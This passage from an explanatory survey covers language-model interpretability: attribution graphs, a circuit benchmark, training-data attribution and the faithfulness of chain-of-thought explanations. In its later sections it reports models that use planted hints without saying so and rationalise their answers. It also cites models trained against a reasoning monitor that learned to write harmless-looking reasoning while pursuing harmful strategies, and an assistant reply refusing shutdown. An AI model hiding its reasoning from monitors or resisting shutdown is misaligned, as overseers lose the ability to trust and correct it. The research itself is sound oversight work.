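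For the main test, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" and found the features that stood for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, although places that were not U.S. states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since the prompt still contained "Dallas" and nothing in it pointed to California. The test doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut, because a strong enough intervention could override both.

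The method leaves other things unexplained:

- **Attention.** The graph shows that information about Texas reached the last word, but not why the attention heads moved it there. On some prompts this is the whole question. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced "B" to a feature that marks the correct option and did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.
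- **Errors.** Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct appears in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 and placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight named groups. The reduced graph had a replacement score of 0.53, which means that only about half of the influence on the answer could be followed back to the words of the prompt without starting from an error.
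- **Features with no clear purpose.** Lindsey and colleagues found one that discourages the model from saying "Austin" just when "Austin" is likely. They suspect that it regulates confidence.

They also say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

Later work supports the Texas step. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers a similar question, using ordinary neurons. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 with high scores, and these fell into much the same groups as in Haiku. Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for all but one of the groups, and suppressing "Texas" again produced the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital. In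 *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues automated the grouping and found that many of the groups for this question hardly affected the output.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested 100 questions about state capitals and found a group for the intermediate state in 97 of them. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling its strength raised that probability. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues could read "Texas" at the last word starting at layer 23 and "Austin" only starting at layer 26, as expected if the model works in two steps.

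### A benchmark for locating circuits and variables

It is hard to tell from one method's success whether another method would have done better, so Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same tasks. Its four tasks are working out which of two people received an object, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions. Four of its five models are language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth appears to be a small network trained to contain a known circuit.

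In the circuit track, a method has to find circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. One of the scores is the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. Some of the results:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Hard science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
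| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

A learned mask has a switch for each connection, which training turns off if doing so doesn't change the model's behaviour. Attribution and mask methods did best overall. Oddly, exact patching did worse than its own approximation on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

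In the causal variable track, researchers start from a hypothesis about a step in the computation and look for where the model stores the result of that step. Suppose a model adds by carrying the one. There is a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of the activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

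Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn directions in activation space, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the individual numbers in an activation vector, which Mueller and colleagues here call "neurons". In an additional task about facts stored for cities, the average scores for changing a city's country in Gemma 2 were 57% for alignment search, 53% for neurons, and 49% for both autoencoder features and copying the entire vector. No method did well on the carry. The models may add without carrying, as Claude did when Anthropic traced its addition.

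This is a weakness of sparse autoencoders, but it concerns variables that researchers have already thought of. The benchmark doesn't measure the main attraction of sparse autoencoders, which is that they can suggest concepts nobody was looking for. For example, the "Texas" features appeared in a graph without anyone training a probe for states.

The organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop then opened the benchmark to other teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the causal variable track. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several circuit methods. On the names task they reached 2.43 for GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with averaged gradients. The score is higher for circuits that help the model answer correctly, and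 it can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues discarded connections that helped on one set of examples and hurt on another. That worked well on most tasks but badly on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where the gap was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. In the causal variable track, letting the learned features be non-linear improved the results.

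With so few entries, mostly on the smaller models, it is too early to say which approach will last.

### Does a task have its own circuit?

A circuit can pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency and still explain little about how the model does a particular task, because its components may be the same for every task or may change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both problems in five models on six tasks. They took the top 10% of units as the circuit for each of 1,000 examples, and defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

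| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers were consistent but not specific. Ablating the addition circuit hurt performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit did. Neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. In Gemma 2, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits and were only slightly more consistent.

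These figures come from attribution patching with averaged gradients. Another gradient method gave the same contrast but chose different components. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So a circuit diagram may reflect the choice of method more than the choice of task, and several different circuits often fit the same behaviour.

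Li and Subramani suggest that a model may generalise well because it reuses the same components for many tasks. If so, the overlap between circuits is a finding about the model rather than a fault of the method. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers, which may do general work such as retrieving stored facts.

The low consistency of neurons may also matter less than it seems, because the study counts exact matches, and a question about Oakland should activate different state neurons from a question about Dallas. In the 97 capital questions where researchers found an intermediate state, the role of the neuron group recurred. Someone who wants to know how the model answers such questions probably cares more about that role than about which neurons fill it.

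### How far to trust a replacement model

Cross-layer transcoders carry an additional risk of reproducing a layer's output by a different route from the model's. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, shows in a toy model with a known multi-step circuit that a cross-layer transcoder can replace the circuit with several one-step circuits that behave the same way. The penalty for active features encourages this because the one-step circuits need fewer of them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. In their tests, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another agreed fairly well with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model (a rank correlation of 0.72), but predictions became much worse over many layers.

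Lindsey and colleagues reply that a graph is a source of hypotheses to test by intervening on the original model. They compare their tools to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. This view seems right for the cases they tested, although their interventions were coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features and used the layer where the effect was largest.

Researchers also have not settled which units to use. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their measures of interpretability and graph quality. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison set weakly active neurons to zero and never tried the same tracing method on all the neurons. In their own tests of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. This circuit was as sparse as one built from autoencoder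 features and had no reconstruction error. They concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to read without automatic grouping and descriptions.

In the Dallas prompt, the Texas step has more support than the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Researchers have found the Texas step with transcoders, with neurons and with a lens, and each time, editing it changed the answer. The direct connection could be a memorised association in Claude, or the transcoder may have collapsed a longer path into one connection.

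## Which training data lie behind an output?

The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude's graph could come from documents that mention both cities, or from documents that contain the question and its answer. The trained model contains no record of which kind of document was responsible. Training data attribution estimates how an output would differ if the model had trained on different documents.

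### From leaving one out to influence functions

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher removes one document z, trains the model again, and compares the loss on the answer, which here is −log P("Austin"):

score of z = loss without z − loss with z

A positive score means that z made "Austin" more likely. The test needs a new training run for every document, and it has the same weakness as deleting single words from a prompt. Thousands of documents state that Austin is the capital of Texas, so removing any one of them barely changes the probability of "Austin", even if removing them all would change the answer.

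Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n documents. The documents' gradients then cancel out, and θ stays where it is. If z gets a little extra weight ε, its additional gradient ε∇L(z) upsets the balance, and θ shifts by some amount Δθ until the gradients cancel again. For a small shift, the average gradient changes by HΔθ, where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. So

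HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δθ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the answer's loss gives the influence function's estimate:

score of z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last term describes how z moves the parameters, and it is small if the model already predicts z well. H⁻¹ makes the shift larger in directions that hardly affect the loss on the other documents, which accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of those documents. The first term measures how much a shift affects the output "Austin".

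A one-parameter model shows how accurate the estimate can be. Let θ be a single guess for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with half the squared error as the loss. The best guess is the mean, 3. For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. H is 1 and there are four numbers, so the estimated shift in θ from removing 6 is −3/4. The true shift is −1, because the new mean is 2. If 6 were one of a thousand numbers that average 3, the estimated shift would be −0.003 and the true shift −0.003003.

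Koh and Liang found a similarly close match when they retrained a simple classifier of handwritten digits. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points out, however, that the formula assumes the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. A language model's loss is not strictly convex, and developers rarely train until it stops falling. H is also far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller tables.

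Readers should also check what the sign of a published score means. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction, but in other papers it marks a harmful one.

### TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

TracIn follows the training run instead of analysing its end point. A training step on z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), which lowers the answer's loss by about η∇L(answer) · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over several saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

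score of z = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(answer, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

This needs neither retraining nor H, but it misses whatever happened between the checkpoints.

Datamodels require retraining, though not once per document. Researchers train many models on random parts of the data and fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which documents it was trained on. Each document's coefficient is its score. This works like LIME, with documents in place of words, and the regression can predict the effect of removing any group of documents without more training.

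TRAK approximates datamodels with only a few trained models. It treats each model's output as a linear function of the model's parameters and compresses the gradients with random projections. It then computes attribution scores from the compressed gradients and averages them over the models.

### Matching text and influential text

OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that also appear in the output. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the system takes each word of the output and finds the longest string starting there that occurs verbatim in the training data. It then discards strings that lie inside longer matches. A sorted index of every position in the data makes this search feasible for trillions of tokens.

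The output for the Dallas prompt is one word, "Austin", which occurs in too many documents for a match to be informative. If the model wrote a full sentence, OLMoTrace might find "the capital of Texas is Austin" in hundreds of places. Such a match shows that the model was trained on those words, but not that it would have answered differently without them. A document can also influence an answer without sharing any phrase with it.

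Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish corroborative sources, which support a claim, from contributive sources, which shaped the model that made it. An encyclopedia article written after training can corroborate "Austin" but can't have contributed to it. A list of other states' capitals may have contributed by teaching the model to answer such questions with a capital, though it doesn't corroborate the answer. A user who wants to check a fact needs corroborative sources, while a developer who wants to know why a model gets the fact wrong needs contributive ones. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a document that both matches the output exactly and strongly influenced it is a good candidate for memorisation.

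### What influence functions find in language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query included an assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

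Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of texts. A passage's influence also fell to almost nothing when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt and output. If that holds for the Dallas question, "Austin is the capital of Texas" may have contributed much less to the answer than "the capital of Texas is Austin".

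These findings depend on the estimates, which Grosse and colleagues did not test against retraining. They say that influence functions match the results of retraining poorly in neural networks, and that the scores instead approximate a more local change, in which the parameters adjust to z but stay close to their trained values, and the model's other predictions barely change. They also searched only a fraction of the training data.

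Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such scores on facts much like the Dallas one. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then another without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two. Among 3,221 facts with enough support in the data, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. The drop was small partly because removing one fact can help the model with another. Without the Warsaw sentences, for example, the model could get "Prague" right for the Czech Republic.

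The researchers then looked at the facts that the first model had learned and the second had not. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were as uninformative as "Buenos Aires, October 23." For the Dallas prompt, the equivalent list would consist mostly of sentences about Austin that never mention Texas. Such sentences may really influence the answer by making "Austin" more likely for any question about a city. But they may also score highly simply because they share a name with the fact. This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because for many facts the researchers removed both kinds of sentence together.

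Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided some of this ambiguity by teaching invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, to a four-billion-parameter model, so that only their own documents could be the source. TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when one document stated each fact, but recovered fewer than 10% of the right documents when 50 did. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents worded like the question made both methods less accurate, while an ordinary keyword search did well throughout.

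Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual training loss. If the model gives a token in a training document the probability p, the token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p. When a model reads "the capital of Texas is" and predicts "Austin" with 99% confidence, this factor shrinks the gradient for "Austin" to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. Averaging over all the other words in the document weakens the signal further. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and tested the change on a separate set of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy fell by 40% when TRAK ranked the documents without the factor, compared with 8% when it ranked them with the factor.

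The Dallas question combines both difficulties, since countless documents state the facts and any capable model is sure of them.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that attribution aims to find the causes of an output, which need not resemble it. The success of keyword search therefore does not make it a better attribution method. If a method gives a low rank to documents that state the fact, it may be wrong, or other documents may have mattered more, and only retraining can show which.

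### How well do the estimates match retraining?

The standard test removes many random parts of the training data, retrains the model each time, and compares the actual losses with the predicted ones. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the method put all the retrained models in the right order and 0 is chance. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, ran the test with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia text:

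| Method | How it works | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | differentiates through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | approximates the run in a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | influence function at the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Most of the gap comes from approximation. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow the training run and found that the largest avoidable error was assuming the wrong training algorithm. Existing formulas assume plain gradient steps, but developers mostly use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between predicted effects and retraining results from 0.43 to 0.83 in one GPT-2 experiment. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to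 0.67 at a low learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at a higher one. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each effect as linear, and it accumulates over later training steps.

Randomness is a separate problem. Two runs on the same documents produce different models if the starting parameters or the order of the documents differ. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of a prediction f̂ into two parts, where f is the retrained model's output and E is an average over random runs:

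E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part is the variation between training runs, which no method can predict from the data. MAGIC avoids this variation by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the documents, so it predicts how this particular model would have turned out with some training data removed. In a fine-tuning test on Gemma-2B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results when 1% of the data was removed, though they become less accurate as more is removed.

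Facts such as the capital of Texas come from pretraining, where the method has not done as well. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Many of MAGIC's scores overflowed over a full training run, and the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.22 after a correction. In a larger model, the correlations over 100-step stretches were between 0.86 and 0.99.

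Even these accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of individual blocks of text barely correlated with the old one (at most 0.09). Patterns across types of data did recur. For instance, worked examples were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. After all worked examples were removed from a later phase of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was removed. A claim that one article taught a model the capital of Texas is therefore much less reliable than a claim about articles of a certain kind.

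### Why some surveys leave it out

Koh and Liang observed that most explanations show how a fixed model reaches a prediction, whereas theirs concerns where the model came from. A survey of methods for analysing finished models can reasonably omit that question. Zhang and colleagues add that data attribution developed in a separate research community. Access probably matters too, since few developers publish their training data. According to Quirke and colleagues, outsiders have only the final checkpoint of open models such as Llama and Qwen, which rules out using MAGIC and SOURCE to study their pretraining.

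Yet no other category of methods can show whether the answer to the Dallas question was in the model's training data. The Texas step doesn't rule this out, since the direct connection beside it might still be a memorised answer. With enough computing power, a researcher could retrain the model without any document that contains both the whole question and its answer. If the direct connection disappeared, it was probably memorised from those documents. If it remained, she could also remove the documents that mention both Dallas and Austin, which include many flight schedules and football reports. Training is partly random, so she would need to repeat each run several times before trusting the result.

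## Can a model's own words explain its answer?

Asking a model why it answered "Austin" takes seconds and gets a reply in plain English, while retraining it to find out where the answer came from is slow and expensive. But a model generates its reasons the same way it generates all its other text, so they may have little to do with what produced the answer.

### Four kinds of self-explanation

Calderon and Reichart define a natural language explanation as text that a system extracts or generates to justify its own prediction. This definition excludes one model's account of another, and therefore most uses of activation verbalisers. The requirements for faithfulness depend on how the system produces the text.

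Some systems explain an answer by extracting passages from the input. For the Dallas prompt, a system might highlight "capital" and "Dallas". The highlighting is faithful if the answer depended on those words. A researcher can check this by deleting them, which should change the answer, and then restoring them and deleting everything else, which should leave the answer unchanged.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. If a model writes "Austin, because Dallas is in Texas", the explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes how the model produced "Austin". Checking this requires evidence other than the explanation itself.

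Other systems write the explanation first and compute the answer from it alone. For example, one step might write "the capital of Texas", and a second step, which never sees the original prompt, turns that into "Austin". This design makes the explanation faithful to the second step, but it does not explain why the first step wrote "Texas".

Chain of thought also comes before the answer, but the model can still see the question when it answers. "Austin" may therefore come from the written steps, directly from the question, or from both. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

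- Causal relevance: the steps matter, so replacing one with its opposite would change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on some undisclosed factor.
- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause, though not every computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic.

Soundness is an odd condition for faithfulness, because a model could accurately report unsound reasoning, such as answering "Oklahoma City" because it places Dallas in Oklahoma. Barez and colleagues say soundness is not a strict requirement, but later call the four conditions jointly necessary.

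### Hints that models use without saying so

One way to test completeness is to introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter, such as B. The models then often picked that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the bias led the models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

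Those models wrote a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into the prompts of two such models and looked at the cases in which a model used the hint:

mention rate = (answers that used the hint and mentioned it) / (answers that used the hint)

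The rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic adds that it was lower on average for harder questions.

On the Dallas prompt, the hint could be "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Houston". If the model switched to "Houston" and wrote only that Houston was once the capital of Texas, which is true, a reader wouldn't know that the hint had changed the answer.

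The rate varies widely with the test. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the special training, did so 7% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an average of 67% for DeepSeek-R1 over five types of hint. In that study, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96% of the hints that involved a grader but only 24% of those that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without the list of hints used.

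Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and argued coherently each time. At least one of the arguments must have been a rationalisation, perhaps of a leaning towards "yes". The researchers also saw models make a mistake and silently correct it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13, so the written steps can't be how it got 13.

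### Truncated and altered reasoning

Researchers can also edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain off after every sentence, asked for the answer at that point, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the full chain. The score is roughly

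1 − (average share of answers that stay the same)

A score of 0 means that the model would have given the same answer without writing out any reasoning. In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a group own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the share of the whole group with at least four is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, did not find it among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the written reasoning.

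| Task | Score, cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its written reasoning for algebra, where it did badly without it, but hardly at all for easy science questions. Larger models relied on it less on most tasks, probably because they could do more without writing out steps. The Dallas question is surely an easy one. A model that is almost certain of "Austin" straight away will probably give the same answer whatever it writes first.

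Lanham and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning helps only by giving the model more computation. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy. Paraphrasing it left accuracy about the same, so the model was apparently not hiding information in its choice of words. The result for dots may not hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite later work by Pfau and colleagues, who trained models that could use meaningless filler to solve problems they could not solve without it.

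Editing tests have the same weakness as ablating components, because deleting a step doesn't change the answer if the model can make up for the loss. An edited chain may also be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer could change just because the text is strange.

### Is chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude from such results that chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer. Another reason they give is that a transformer runs many computations in parallel, while text presents steps one at a time. In the Dallas case, Claude's circuit contained a path through "Texas" and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The sentence "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" describes only the path through "Texas". Barez and colleagues suspect that this mismatch will persist in larger models, though they acknowledge that most of the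 evidence comes from small ones. They criticize research practice as much as the models, estimating that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought base central claims on the assumption that it accurately describes the computation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, since any short text leaves things out. They reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains failed to mention the hint, but many of those chains passed other tests. In some settings, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in up to 60% of cases, so the model had been using what it wrote. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. A professor's hint could, for instance, lead the model to write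 about Houston's history, which could then lead it to answer "Houston". The text would be a cause of the answer without showing where the idea came from.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 and the professor's hint, this came close to 90% with 16 answers. But if each answer mentions the hint with probability p, the chance is

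1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

which already reaches 89% when p is 13%. Someone who reads a single answer would still miss the hint 87% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting, extra samples hardly helped.

Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful seems to depend on whether the model needs to write it out to reach the answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, an August 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with mathematics problems that the models could not solve. Each prompt included one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to decode, such as an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser. METR measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing out any reasoning.

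When a clue required written steps, the models' reasoning almost always showed them. In 21,272 runs, METR found three in which the reasoning may have omitted both the steps and any mention of using a clue. A second model, which was given the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not. It did nearly as well on the trivial clues, even though the reasoning often did not acknowledge them.

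This standard is more lenient than the one in the earlier hint tests. METR would accept a model that wrote that it had dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, as long as the calculation was there. The result is therefore stronger evidence that necessary steps appear in the text than that the model gives an honest reason for taking them. METR also used a special prompt, because the models otherwise ignored many of the clues. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot similarly found that 11 models from six families followed simple hints without saying so, but rarely did this with hints that required computation.

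Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less on harder questions is consistent with this, because the hint was easy to use even when the question was hard. A model can copy "the answer is C" in one step, without needing to write the hint down.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues, in more general terms, that a chain of thought can serve as a record of reasoning only in a system that reasons with it. Barez and colleagues largely accept this and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. That seems right, because a chain of thought is weak evidence about how a model answers the Dallas question but much better evidence about how it finishes a ten-step calculation.

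Training can make even necessary reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues (2025, cited by Barez and colleagues) trained models with a reward that depended partly on a monitor's verdict on their written reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

### Do self-explanations help predict behaviour?

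Hint tests are becoming harder to run because newer models often ignore the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. This test doesn't depend on tricking the model.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a second real case that differed in at most two details, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is

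normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it closes 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, of the gap to perfect accuracy. This gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. By topic, it was highest for questions about diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%).

An explanation could help merely by being sensible. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (for Qwen 3, from 34.2% to 31.2%). So a model's own explanation seems to contain some information about the model that another model's explanation lacks, but the other model's explanation still provides about nine tenths of the benefit.

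In roughly 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Checking whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour is also a weaker test than checking whether it matches the model's computation. An explanation that mentions Texas would help people predict that the model will answer "Sacramento" for Oakland, even if the model had memorised a capital for every city instead of working out the state first.

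People may benefit less from a model's explanations than other models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the participants' confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. When language models made the predictions, chains of thought helped no more than reasons written after the answer.

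### Training models to describe themselves

Ordinary training rewards explanations that people like, and rarely checks them against the model's internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on questions whose answers they could find out with other interpretability methods. There were three kinds:

- What does this direction in activation space stand for? The right answers were descriptions that an automated procedure had written for features from a sparse autoencoder.
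- What happens to the output after a certain patch? The researchers ran the patching experiment to find out. In the Dallas case, the question could be what the model would say if its activation above "Dallas" came from the Oakland prompt, and the right answer might be "changes to Sacramento".
- What happens if part of the prompt is missing? The researchers deleted a hint, such as "Hint: B", and ran the model again.

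Training then raised the probability that the explaining model gives to the right description. The model under study stayed fixed, so the explainer was a retrained copy of it and "self-explanation" applies only loosely. The scores are out of 100:

| Question | Model under study | Explained by its own copy | Explained by another model | Without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
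| Result of a patch | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0 |
| Result of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9 |

The copy did better each time. Using a larger model did not make up the difference, as Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1 on the meaning of directions. The copy also learned faster, reaching between 71% and 89% of its final scores on directions and activations with 0.8% of the training data.

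Li and colleagues call this privileged access, but it may have a more ordinary explanation than self-knowledge. For the first two questions, the explainer receives vectors from the model under study, and a copy of that model already uses the same format. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, described Llama 3.1's features as well as the copy did. Llama 3.1 70B improved a great deal when the researchers gave it a better translation between the two formats. For the hint questions, which involve no vectors, a copy can predict the original's answer by working out its own.

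The explanations are also limited by the methods that supplied the training answers. If an automated description of a feature is wrong, a model trained on it learns to repeat the error, at least in part. Some errors seem to average out, since the trained model's descriptions predicted where features were active slightly better than the original descriptions did.

### Tests for a self-report

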